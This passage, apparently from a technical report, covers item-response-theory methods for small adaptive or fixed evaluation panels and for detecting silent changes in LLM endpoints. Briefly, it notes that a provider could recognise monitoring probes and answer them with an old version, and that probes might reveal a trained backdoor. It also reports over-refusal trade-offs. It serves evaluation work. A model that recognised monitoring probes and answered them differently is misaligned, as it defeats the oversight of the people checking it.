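A variant of the greedy rule divides the bank into four equal groups by difficulty, then takes items from each group in turn so that the panel covers the whole range.

Choosing by totals can produce a panel that measures some models well and others poorly. Suppose two calibration models have abilities of −1 and 1, and the bank has several items like the easy one in the table and several like the sharp one. Each sharp item has a total of 2.27 and each easy item 0.36, so a two-item panel chosen by totals has two sharp items. Its standard error is 0.47 for the strong model but 4.7 for the weak one, so it provides almost no information about the weak model. The greedy rule adds an easy item first and then a sharp one, which gives standard errors of 0.65 for the strong model and 1.9 for the weak one. It avoids the problem because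 more information about an already well-measured model barely reduces the sum. In tests on six safety benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues found that choosing by totals was usually the worst of the three rules.

A team that monitors one model could sum Fisher information over only that model's recent versions, which would concentrate the panel's information near the model's current ability. The panel would measure a much weaker version imprecisely, but a drop that large would be obvious anyway.

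### The adaptive loop

Adaptive testing avoids this compromise by choosing items separately for each model. Test designers developed the method for human exams, where it is known as computerized adaptive testing.

1. Start with a guess at the model's ability, usually 0, the average of the calibration models.
2. Choose the unused item with the most information at the current estimate.
3. Run the item on the model and score the answer.
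4. Update the estimate using all the results so far, with the item parameters held fixed.
5. Stop if the standard error is below a chosen limit or the budget has run out. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The update usually includes a prior, a bell curve of the abilities that seem plausible before the test. Without one, a model that passed its first item would get an infinite ability estimate. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every item has a discrimination of 1.5. The model passes an item of difficulty 0, which raises the most probable ability to 0.49. It then fails an item of difficulty 0.5, and the estimate falls to 0.13. After both items, the standard error has fallen from 1 to about 0.69.

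A prior also pulls every estimate toward the average, which shrinks the estimated difference between two versions. With the 25 well-matched items in the earlier example, it would shrink by about 7%.

If the tester always takes the most informative item, a few items will appear in many tests. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a system for testing language models that instead draws each item at random from the five most informative ones. This loses a little information but keeps the test from relying too much on one type of item. On average, two models shared only 11% to 23% of their items, depending on the benchmark. At that rate, two 40-item tests would share between four and nine items. Successive versions of one model would probably share more, because they have similar abilities.

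### Several abilities at once

When a model has several abilities, each item's information becomes a matrix:

P(1 − P) × a aᵀ

Here a is the column of the item's discriminations, one for each ability, and aᵀ is the same list written as a row. The diagonal entries give the item's information about each ability. The other entries are nonzero when the item depends on both of the corresponding abilities. The tester adds the matrices of all the items run so far to get M. *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026) notes that testers often use the inverse of M to approximate the variances and covariances of the ability estimates.

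There are several ways to define the most informative item in this case. D-optimal selection chooses the item that makes the determinant of M largest, which makes the region of plausible abilities as small as possible. Adding an item multiplies the determinant by

1 + P(1 − P) × aᵀM⁻¹a

so the tester only has to find the item with the largest second term.

Suppose the two abilities are mathematics and law, and the items so far have given 4 units of information about mathematics and 1 about law. A mathematics item with discriminations (1.5, 0) and a 50% chance of a pass gives 0.25 × 1.5² / 4, or 0.14. A law item with discriminations (0, 1) and the same chance gives 0.25 × 1² / 1, or 0.25. The D-optimal rule chooses the law item, even though it is less discriminating, because the items so far have measured the model's ability in law less precisely.

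### Following models through training

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested the adaptive loop on models still in training. This resembles monitoring because it compares successive versions of the same model. They tested between 61 and 94 saved versions of each of six open models on six benchmarks. They fitted a separate two-parameter model for each benchmark, using results from 102 other language models.

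The paper measures noise by adding up the sizes of all the changes between consecutive checkpoints and dividing by the net change from the first checkpoint to the last. A curve that only rises scores about 1, and one that jumps around scores higher.

| Items per test | Random items, plain score | Random items, IRT ability | Adaptive items, IRT ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
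| 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 50 or more items, most of the improvement came from choosing items adaptively. Converting results on random items to ability estimates helped much less, and not at all with 500 items. The fixed 100-item panels from *tinyBenchmarks* scored 30.5, worse than random sampling. A panel designed to estimate scores can evidently be noisy when used to track one model over time.

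However, this measure treats every reversal as noise. If a model really lost an ability at one point in training and later recovered it, a test that detected the loss would get a worse score than one that missed it. Adaptive tests produce smoother curves, but the results don't show how often these tests detect a regression.

Adaptive selection also avoided faulty items. An adaptive test of 100 MMLU items included 0.01 mislabeled items on average, compared with 0.75 in a random test. Models of all abilities tend to perform erratically on mislabeled items, so these items have low discrimination and provide little information.

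The number of items needed for a given precision changed during training. Hofmann and colleagues stopped one series of tests when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighboring models on a public leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

They also point out a limit on adaptive testing as models improve. IRT cannot distinguish the difficulties of items that every calibration model failed, so it gives them all the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all the calibration models will quickly reach those items, and the test will then have no basis for choosing among them. The item parameters therefore need regular updates with results from newer models.

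### Stopping at a chosen precision

Li and colleagues calibrated ATLAS on more than 3,000 models from a public leaderboard, holding out 10% for testing. They used five benchmarks and added a third item parameter for the chance that a weak model passes by guessing. ATLAS ran at least 30 and at most 500 items, stopping within that range when the standard error fell to a limit of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

With the strictest limit, ATLAS used an average of 41 of the 5,600 HellaSwag items. Its average error in estimating ability was 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. The advantage was smaller when the researchers converted the estimates back to ordinary scores, with errors of 2.0 points for ATLAS and 2.4 for random sampling. On TruthfulQA, ATLAS had a larger error than random sampling (2.3 points compared with 2.1), but it used 48 items instead of 100.

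The reported standard errors also look too small. With a standard error of 0.1, the average absolute error should be about 0.08. It was 0.064 on TruthfulQA, but nearly twice the expected 0.08 on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. A likely reason is that selecting items with the highest estimated discriminations favors items whose discriminations the calibration overestimated. Different estimation methods for the short test and the full bank may also contribute. A tester who relied on these standard errors to compare two versions would get more false alarms than expected.

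Calibration also becomes less accurate with time. On ARC, a test of school science, Li and colleagues calibrated on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. With the strictest limit, splitting the models by date instead of at random raised the average error in ability from 0.084 to 0.126 and the error in the ordinary score from 3.2 to 4.4 points.

### Predicting tasks the model has not attempted

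*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026) examines whether a short test can predict a model's results on other tasks. It introduces WILD, a dataset of the results of 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks in 27 benchmarks. The experiments repeatedly calibrate on 55 of the models and test the other 10.

The IRT model has one general ability that affects every item and a few others that affect some items more than others. V-optimal selection chose items to minimize the uncertainty of the IRT model's predictions for a target set of items, instead of the uncertainty of the abilities. On 112 tasks that the tested model had not attempted, the average error in predicted scores was below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 after 128. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because each task's measured score came from only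 128 items. Adaptive selection beat choosing all the items in advance at every budget except the largest.

Items can differ greatly in how many tokens they use. With GPT-4o, one kind of reasoning puzzle about faulty tables used 60 times as many tokens as a question about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided each item's selection score by the average number of tokens that the calibration models used on it. This reduced the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the items that used the fewest tokens worked much worse, because many of them were uninformative. The same division could help a tester choose among agent tasks that take minutes or hours.

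Predictions with an error of 7 points are useful for a rough profile of an unfamiliar model but too imprecise for comparing two similar versions. They would also miss damage to a single skill the test did not include, because they rely on how the tasks were related in the calibration models.

### A production agent at Meta

She and Lin tested these methods on the history of a single system, Meta's data-analysis agent. Internal analysts wrote the benchmark's 519 questions, and an automated grader marked each answer pass or fail. The researchers collected 574 runs of the benchmark over 52 days. They calibrated on the 287 runs from the first 28 days and tested on the 287 from the remaining 24. This chronological split imitates real use, in which a team has only past results when it chooses a panel.

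For the fixed panels, they fitted a Rasch model and sorted the questions by difficulty. They split the sorted list into equal groups, one for each question in the panel, and took the question nearest the middle of each group. They estimated the full score with gp-IRT, the *tinyBenchmarks* method that blends observed results with IRT predictions. One adaptive test used the Rasch model, and the other used a model with several abilities and D-optimal selection. Both adaptive tests used p-IRT to predict the results of the unused questions. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

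| Questions run | Random sample | Fixed panel | Rasch adaptive test | Multidimensional adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 20 | 7.22 | 5.51 | 9.79 | 3.90 |
| 30 | 5.86 | 4.35 | 6.50 | 3.27 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

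With 10 to 50 questions, the Rasch adaptive test did worse than a random sample. The Rasch model gives every question the same discrimination, so the test chooses the questions whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate. A short test therefore covers only a narrow band of difficulty, and p-IRT has to predict results on easier and harder questions from that band. This probably explains the poor results, since the fixed panel used the same Rasch model but covered the whole range of difficulty and did much better.

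The multidimensional test had the smallest error at every budget. She and Lin state that its advantage was largest at 100 questions, but in their figures it was much larger at 10. They attribute the advantage to D-optimal selection, which can choose questions about abilities the test has not yet covered.

More complicated ways of choosing the fixed panel did not consistently help. Grouping questions by their past results gave smaller errors than grouping by difficulty at 30 to 100 questions, but with 200 or more it did worse than random sampling. Clustering by IRT parameters, which had worked well in *tinyBenchmarks*, also did worse than random sampling at these sizes. She and Lin suggest that past runs of one agent may contain too few distinct patterns to fit the parameters reliably.

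They also tried reusing old results. If a question had nearly always passed or nearly always failed during the previous seven days, they recorded the usual result without running it. With about 20% of the questions left to run, the average error was 7.36 points, but the ranking of runs was still fairly accurate (correlation 0.90). The method is unsuitable for detecting change because it assumes that the reused results have not changed.

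The fixed panels also worked for other agents. She and Lin applied them without recalibration to 299 runs from five agent families with different tools and models. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random samples. Across all five families combined, the panels beat random sampling at 11 of 12 budgets.

The results within a single family were less encouraging. For one family with 51 runs, the 200-question panel estimated scores more accurately than random samples did but ranked the runs less accurately (a correlation of 0.51 versus 0.62). Runs within a family probably have similar scores, so even small errors can change their order. A team comparing successive versions of one agent faces this harder problem.

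The panels needed little calibration data. With 14 runs from a single day, the error at 200 questions was 1.41 points, almost the same as with all 287 runs. She and Lin suggest that the agent was fairly mature and changed little from day to day. If so, the study offers little evidence about how the panels would perform after a major update.

Although the multidimensional adaptive test was more accurate, the team deployed the fixed panels of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. Users know in advance how much work a fixed panel involves, and Meta's evaluation system can run all its questions in parallel, whereas an adaptive test has to wait for each result before choosing the next question. Running the same questions every time also lets developers see which results changed. She and Lin recommend recalibrating after major changes to the agent and running the full benchmark from time to time to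 check the panel's error.

She and Lin acknowledge that they did not measure regression detection. Their data also come from one benchmark at one company, and they tested only the fixed panels on other agents.

### Adaptive or fixed panels for monitoring

Adaptive tests may not be better at comparing versions, even though they score each version more precisely. At 200 questions, the average errors in the Meta study were 1.03 points for the multidimensional adaptive test and 1.40 for the fixed panel. If the errors for two versions were independent, the smallest change detectable with 80% power would be about 5 points for the adaptive test and 7 for the fixed panel. But both versions answer the same questions on a fixed panel, so some of the error cancels when their scores are compared.

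The fixed panel would measure the difference more precisely than the adaptive test if the panel's errors had a correlation above about 0.46 and the adaptive test's errors had none. The adaptive errors would probably be correlated too, because similar versions receive many of the same questions. She and Lin do not report either correlation, so their study doesn't show which method detects change better.

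Errors in the item parameters cancel in the same way when both versions receive the same items. If the calibration underestimates an item's difficulty, both ability estimates are slightly too low, and the difference between them changes little. If only one version receives that item, only its estimate is too low, and the estimated difference is off by the same amount.

A fixed panel also allows the tests described earlier for individual items. McNemar's test, the Fisher exact test and any count of churn require results from both versions on the same items. Adaptive testing gives an ability estimate for each version, but the tester can compare individual results only on items that both versions received. A version that fails its first few items also gets easier ones afterward, so the tester may never learn whether it can still do the harder tasks that the baseline version passed. The tester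 can run the baseline on the new version's items, but this takes additional runs and is impossible if the baseline is no longer available, as after a silent update.

Evidence from human testing suggests that short adaptive tests can preserve overall change scores. *Computerized adaptive testing of population psychological distress* simulated adaptive versions of a 30-question survey given on two occasions. Changes in estimated distress correlated at 0.99 or higher with changes on the full survey when the adaptive tests had a reliability of at least 0.94, and at about 0.90 when the reliability was 0.75. These correlations are only for overall distress, so a short test could match them and still miss changes in particular answers.

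Adaptive tests have a clearer advantage when a new version is unlike the calibration models. Balkır and colleagues compared adaptive tests with fixed panels of equal cost on tasks with continuous scores, such as translation and summarization. For models from families in the calibration data, the two methods performed similarly. The average Kendall correlation with the full ranking was 0.75 for the adaptive test and 0.71 for the fixed panel, and each did best on four of the nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. For three models from families missing from the calibration data, the averages were 0.76 for the adaptive test and 0.63 for the fixed panel. The fixed panel ranked all three correctly on five of the nine combinations, but on two others it usually put most of the pairs in the wrong order. The size of the advantage is uncertain because, with only three models, one misordered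 pair changes the correlation a lot.

Balkır and colleagues also stop testing once they are confident which of two models is better. This saves items when the difference is large, but checking after every item raises the chance of a false alarm. They report that 99% of their confident orderings were correct, but most of their pairs of models differed, so the figure does not measure the false-alarm rate for an unchanged model. A tester who wants to stop early can use testing by betting instead.

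Adaptive testing may be too slow for long agent tasks. Forty tasks of up to three hours each could take five days to run one after another, but the tasks in a fixed panel could all run at once and finish in three hours. Choosing several tasks at a time would reduce the delay but lose some of the benefit of adapting.

Spagliardi and colleagues recommend adaptive selection when efficiency and accurate ranking matter most, and fixed panels when comparability and simplicity do. Monitoring usually calls for a fixed panel, because a team has to compare the same behaviors across many releases and find out what changed. An adaptive test is more useful after a major release, when the new version may pass nearly every item on the old panel and the team needs to estimate its ability before choosing a new panel.

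## Choosing items for sensitivity to change

Fisher information about ability is a good guide to choosing items when an update raises or lowers the model's ability. But an update can also break a data format or remove a refusal, and the items that best measure ability may detect such changes poorly. The tester therefore has to decide which kind of change the panel should detect.

### Signal per run

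Suppose the baseline version passes an item with probability p, and the tester has run it often enough to know p accurately. An update then lowers the probability by d. The result of each run has a variance of about p(1 − p), so after n runs the change is d / √(p(1 − p)/n) standard errors from zero. Squaring this and dividing by n gives

signal per run = d² / (p(1 − p))

An item's signal is the squared change in its pass rate divided by the variance of the baseline's results on it. To detect the change 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, the tester needs a number of runs equal to 7.84 (2.80 squared) divided by the signal. If the pass rate falls by 5 points, the signal is 0.053 for an item that the baseline passes 95% of the time and 0.010 for one that it passes half the time. The easier item gives about five times the signal because its results vary less from run to run.

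A fall in ability does not lower every pass rate equally. In the two-parameter model, a small fall of δ lowers the pass rate by about a × p(1 − p) × δ, where a is the item's discrimination. With this value for d, the signal becomes

a² × p(1 − p) × δ²

which is the item's Fisher information about ability multiplied by δ². The item that the baseline passes half the time now has five times the signal of the 95% item. The table compares the two kinds of change for items with a discrimination of 1.

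| Baseline pass rate | Fall in pass rate if ability drops by 0.2 | Runs to detect that drop in ability | Runs to detect a 5-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 784 | 784 |
| 80% | 3.2 points | 1,225 | 502 |
| 95% | 1.0 point | about 4,100 | 149 |
| 99% | 0.2 points | about 19,800 | 31 |

These formulas are approximations for small changes. They assume the variance stays the same, but it rises as an easy item gets harder. With this correction, detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 185 runs instead of 149, and detecting a fall from 99% to 94% takes about 62 instead of 31. Easy items still have a large advantage, though it is smaller than in the table.

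Ceiling items, which the baseline passes almost every time, are especially good for detecting a complete break. Suppose an item's pass rate falls from 98% to 20%. A tester who runs it three times and raises an alarm after at least two failures will detect the break 90% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. If the pass rate instead falls from 50% to 20%, the tester needs about 19 runs to detect the drop 80% of the time, even with a looser false-alarm rate of 5%. But a bank may contain hundreds of ceiling items, each unlikely to break, so the tester also has to consider which ones an update is likely to affect.

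A plain average can weaken the signal from easy items. Suppose a panel has ten items with a 95% pass rate and ten with a 50% pass rate, and all fall by 5 points. With one run of each, the ten easy items alone give a signal of 0.53. The plain average of the whole panel gives only 0.34, because the harder items add more noise than signal. Weighting each item by 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is its pass rate, raises the signal to 0.63. These weights suit equal falls in pass rate, but a tester looking for a fall in ability would weight items by their discrimination instead.

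### Measuring change in one test-taker

Psychologists can detect a change in one person's ability with a method called adaptive measurement of change. Snodgress (2024), in *Adaptive Profile Difference Analysis with Applications to Personality Assessment*, traces it to Weiss and Kingsbury in 1984. The person takes an adaptive test twice, and the tester reports a change if the 95% confidence intervals for the two ability estimates do not overlap.

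This rule is stricter than an ordinary 5% test. With equal standard errors, the estimates have to differ by 3.92 standard errors before the intervals separate, while the test requires a difference of only 2.77. The rule's false-alarm rate is therefore about 0.6%, and it misses many changes that the test would catch.

Finkelman and colleagues introduced two more powerful tests in 2010. Both use a pooled ability estimate, which treats all the answers from both occasions as coming from one unchanged person. The Z-test divides the difference between the two separate estimates by its standard error at the pooled ability. The likelihood-ratio test compares how well one ability explains all the answers with how well two separate abilities do:

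−2 × ln(likelihood with one ability / likelihood with two abilities)

At the 5% level, a result counts as a change if it is above 3.84 on the likelihood-ratio test or above 1.96 on the Z-test. For example, if the baseline version passes 17 of 25 items, each with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0, and the new version passes 8, the likelihood-ratio test gives 6.6 and the Z-test gives 2.67, so both count as changes.

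According to Snodgress, these tests kept false alarms close to 5% in Finkelman's simulations. Their power was near 90% for ability changes of one unit or more, but below about 50% for a half-unit change. Letting the test stop early reduced the number of items by 40% to 50% for the larger changes, but only by about 10% for the half-unit change.

Kim-Kang and Weiss, in *Adaptive measurement of individual change* (2008), found that adaptive tests measured change better than conventional tests under every condition they simulated. The adaptive tests also worked equally well across the whole range of ability. Their advantage would probably be smaller for a team monitoring one model, because the team can match a fixed panel to that model, while a conventional test has to suit people of very different abilities.

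*Adaptive Measurement of Change in the Context of Item Parameter Drift* points out that earlier work on the method assumed that each item's parameters stay constant between occasions. A model update can easily violate this assumption. If an update breaks the model's handling of one data format, the items that use that format become much harder while the model's general ability stays the same. In human testing, such drift distorts the measurement of ability, but in model monitoring it may be the change that the tester wants to find.

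### Kullback-Leibler information

Fisher information describes how well an item distinguishes one ability from others very close to it. Kullback-Leibler information describes how well the item distinguishes two particular abilities, however far apart. If the pass probability is P_old at the baseline's ability and P_new at the new one, the item provides

K = P_new × ln(P_new / P_old) + (1 − P_new) × ln((1 − P_new) / (1 − P_old))

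This is the average evidence from one run when the ability has changed, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Suppose the baseline has an ability of 1 and the tester wants to detect a fall to 0. The table compares three items, each with a discrimination of 1.5.

| Difficulty | Baseline pass rate | Pass rate after the fall | Fisher information about ability at the baseline | Kullback-Leibler information |
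|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 18% | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 32% | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 82% | 50% | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The hardest item has the most Fisher information at the baseline's ability, but either of the easier items is better for detecting this fall. It would take about 14 items like the hardest one, or about 11 like the middle one, to make the results 20 times as likely under the lower ability as under the old one. A tester worried about a substantial loss of ability should therefore choose items somewhat easier than the ones that best measure the baseline.

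*A Global Information Approach to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Chang and Ying, 1996) proposed choosing items by their Kullback-Leibler information. The aim was to estimate ability, particularly at the start of an adaptive test, when the current estimate may be far from the truth. An item with high Fisher information at a wrong estimate may provide little information about the person's real ability. The proposed rule adds up each item's Kullback-Leibler information over an interval around the current estimate and chooses the item with the largest total. The interval narrows as the test goes on. Once it is very narrow, the rule chooses the same items as maximum Fisher information, because Fisher information is the curvature of the Kullback-Leibler curve at the current estimate.

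Fisher information and Kullback-Leibler information can rank the same two items differently. In one example, the first item has a discrimination of 2.0 and a 10% chance of being passed by guessing, and the second has a discrimination of 1.5 and no guessing. At an estimated ability of 0, the first has more Fisher information, but the second has more Kullback-Leibler information over a wide interval.

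The improvement was modest. In simulations with 254 items from a US reading assessment, Chang and Ying found smaller errors mainly early in the test, and after 30 items the two rules were essentially equal. Snodgress reports that Finkelman and colleagues found only a very slight advantage for Kullback-Leibler selection when detecting change. *Effects of Item-Selection Criteria on Classification Testing* (2000) also found very small differences between the two rules for sorting people into categories. All these simulations assumed that answers depend on ability, so they do not show which items would detect a change in something else.

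### Inputs on the border between two answers

A tester who only wants to know whether a model has changed can use prompts that test no useful skill. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for border inputs, prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the answer. A tiny change in the model's weights can break the tie.

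A model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. If only two tokens have a real chance and their logits differ by g, the probability of the higher-scoring one at temperature T is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

This is the same curve as in item response theory, with 1/T as the discrimination. If an update changes the gap g by a small amount, the signal per run is

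p(1 − p) × (change in g)² / T²

Lowering the temperature makes the curve steeper, which greatly increases the signal for a tied prompt. For any other prompt, p soon gets so close to 1 that the answer never varies. The table gives the approximate number of runs needed to detect a change of 0.01 in the gap, assuming the tester knows the old probabilities.

| Temperature | Two tokens tied | One token ahead by 1 |
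|---|---|---|
| 1 | 314,000 | 399,000 |
| 0.1 | 3,100 | 17 million |
| 0.01 | 31 | no realistic number |

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any number of tokens. They show that the power of the best possible test for a small change depends on one signal-to-noise ratio, whose square is

(Jh)ᵀ F⁻¹ (Jh)

J is the Jacobian, a table of how quickly each output probability changes as each of the model's weights changes. h is the direction of the update, so Jh is the change in the probabilities per unit of update. F is the covariance matrix of a single sampled token, and its inverse is the Fisher information about the output probabilities. With two possible tokens, the expression reduces to d²/(p(1 − p)), the signal per run from the start of this section. As the temperature approaches zero, the expression falls to zero if one token is the most likely, but grows without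 limit for almost every direction of update if two or more tokens are tied for most likely.

Exact ties should almost never occur, because logits can take any value. The researchers attribute the many ties they found to rounding and to small numerical differences between runs on real servers. The theorem describes random sampling at very low temperatures, but at temperature zero the software does not sample at random, so these numerical differences probably cause most of the variation between answers. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many endpoints behave differently at exactly zero than the trend at low temperatures would suggest, and has no firm explanation. The case for the method therefore rests more on its experiments than on the theorem.

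### Finding and using border inputs

The method, called B3IT, needs only the model's answers:

1. Send a large number of very short prompts, usually one token each, three times at temperature zero, and ask for a single token in reply.
2. Keep five prompts that produce more than one answer. An evenly tied prompt has a 75% chance of doing so in three tries.
3. Send each of the five 50 times to record how often each answer appears.
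4. At every later check, send each prompt three times and compare the answers with the saved ones.

The comparison uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each answer. Suppose the saved answers to a prompt were split evenly between two tokens. If all three new answers are the first token, the distance is 0.5. If two are the first token and one is the second, it is about 0.17. The tester averages the distances for the five prompts and raises an alarm if the average is above a chosen threshold.

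A single prompt would be unreliable, because an unchanged model gives three identical answers to a prompt with two equally likely answers a quarter of the time. It does so on all five prompts at once in only one check out of 1,024, on average. With hourly checks, that is still eight or nine false alarms a year, so a tester should wait for a change to persist before acting on it.

### Tests on slightly altered models

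To measure sensitivity, the researchers used TinyChange, a benchmark they had built for their earlier study of log probabilities. TinyChange makes altered copies of open models by training them a little further, deleting some of their weights, or adding random noise to them. The smallest amount of training is one step on one conversation. The training data come from ordinary chats with GPT-4, so the effect on behavior should be subtle.

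The first trial on this benchmark tested the log-probability method, which sends a single letter and records the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues averaged each token's log probability over ten requests to each version, then measured how far apart the averages were. They tested 58 altered copies of each of five models and compared the method with two others. One asked 100 algebra questions ten times each and averaged the absolute change in accuracy on each question, so gains and losses could not cancel out. The other compared 50-token answers to 25 prompts.

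They scored each method by AUC, the probability that an altered copy produces a larger test result than an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for log probabilities and algebra questions overlap, so the clearest advantage is lower cost. LoRA training, which changes a model through a small set of added weights, was hard to detect with any method. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary training.

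Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities, but B3IT works without them. On altered copies of nine open models, Chauvin and colleagues report an AUC of 0.90 for B3IT at $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also used only the model's answers reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. Log-probability tracking was somewhat more accurate than B3IT. B3IT's AUC was 0.87 for copies altered by a single step of training.

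AUC averages performance over all thresholds, including ones that would be useless for hourly monitoring, so an AUC of 0.90 does not guarantee a low false-alarm rate.

### Results on live endpoints

The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 fairly cheap commercial endpoints. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 76% of them, and on 78% when they included models that could answer only after some reasoning. They could not use the method on two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

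Whether a prompt is a border input also depends on the server. An earlier search found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's service but none in about 15,000 requests to the same model on Amazon Bedrock. A provider that made its answers fully repeatable would probably eliminate border inputs at temperature zero, though a tester could still look for them at a slightly higher temperature.

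They then monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this standard. Together AI's public changelog confirms that one of the changes came from redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. Two others may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model. The remaining five have no outside confirmation, and nobody knows how many changes the method missed, so the study cannot give an error rate for real endpoints. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

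### Detecting a change without identifying it

These probes do not show which behavior changed or whether the change matters. In the log-probability study, one of the 37 suspected changes was probably only a superficial difference in how the endpoint displayed tokens, because the probabilities had stayed the same. Behavioral tests such as the one by Richter and colleagues measure a particular behavior, but they need many more tokens.

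An announced new version will nearly always trigger an alarm, so the tester learns nothing new from the alarm. The tester also needs to replace the border inputs after such an update. Chauvin and colleagues found that a border input for one model was hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model (odds ratio 1.07).

The probes are more useful between announced releases. They show when to run the panel, and they can help a tester check that the baseline version did not change during the run. A probe might also reveal that someone had trained a backdoor into the model, because the training could shift a near-tie on an unrelated prompt.

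The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because a provider could shorten answers without affecting the first token, or send only certain topics to a different model. It could also recognize the probes and answer them with the old version.

Changes that affect only some requests are also hard to detect. Chauvin and colleagues mention a 2025 fault at Anthropic that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at its peak. If such a fault made the affected servers always give the same answer to an evenly tied prompt, that answer's overall share would rise only from 50% to 58%. By the signal formula, a tester would need about 300 answers to detect this rise reliably, but a routine B3IT check collects 15.

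## Safety behaviors in a small panel

Unlike capability tests, which measure what a model can do, safety tests measure what it tends to do, such as whether it refuses to help someone build a weapon. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes this tendency as a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the new model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

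Modern models give safe answers to most safety items, so a tester usually has to look for changes in small failure rates. Even people trying to cause failures seldom succeed. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, includes a November 2026 contest to break the safeguards of 24 models. Between 0.3% and 11.4% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

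Safety also consists of several tendencies, and one can improve while another gets worse. A model that refuses more harmful requests may also start refusing harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process.

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 language models to 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. They fitted a separate two-parameter item response model to each benchmark and counted a response as a pass if the benchmark rewards it. They then compared the estimated abilities of the 134 language models with a valid score on every item.

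HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

An average over such benchmarks can hide a change. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, and an update changes these rates to 96% and 74%. The average stays at 85%. In a suite with three benchmarks like HarmBench and one like OR-Bench-Hard, the same update would raise the average by 3 points. The researchers' online post, also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, warns that a single safety score may count one tendency several times or cancel it against its opposite.

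These correlations are between different models, so they don't show that every update trades one tendency for the other. A panel with separate scores for harmful and harmless requests can distinguish greater caution, which moves the scores in opposite directions, from better judgment, which can raise both.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used factor analysis to look for a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations. A single factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities. Three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01), so a panel made only of refusal items would give almost no information about truthfulness.

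The names are tentative summaries, not validated concepts. Each of the three groups of benchmarks also had its own scoring method. Language models graded the four benchmarks in the refusal group, smaller trained scorers graded the two in the truthfulness group, and a search for particular strings scored the two in the contextual-harm group. Some of the structure may therefore come from the scorers. Differences in scoring would not explain the negative correlations, since language models graded both sides of that comparison.

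### Ranking models with a few safety items

Spagliardi and colleagues tested how much they could shorten six safety benchmarks. They took results for four from a public leaderboard and ran the other two themselves for about $100. They reduced every result to safe or unsafe, counting only the highest safety grade as safe, and fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark. On WMDP, a wrong answer counts as safe because the multiple-choice questions test biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

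In each trial, the researchers held out 10 models at random and used the rest to fit the item parameters and choose the items. They ranked the 10 models by estimated ability on the chosen items and compared this ranking with the ranking by full score. They averaged the results over 70 to 100 trials. The table gives the rank correlations at the smallest size where adaptive selection reached 0.90. The greedy rule chose the fixed panels.

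| Benchmark | Models | Items in bank | Items run | Adaptive | Fixed panel | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
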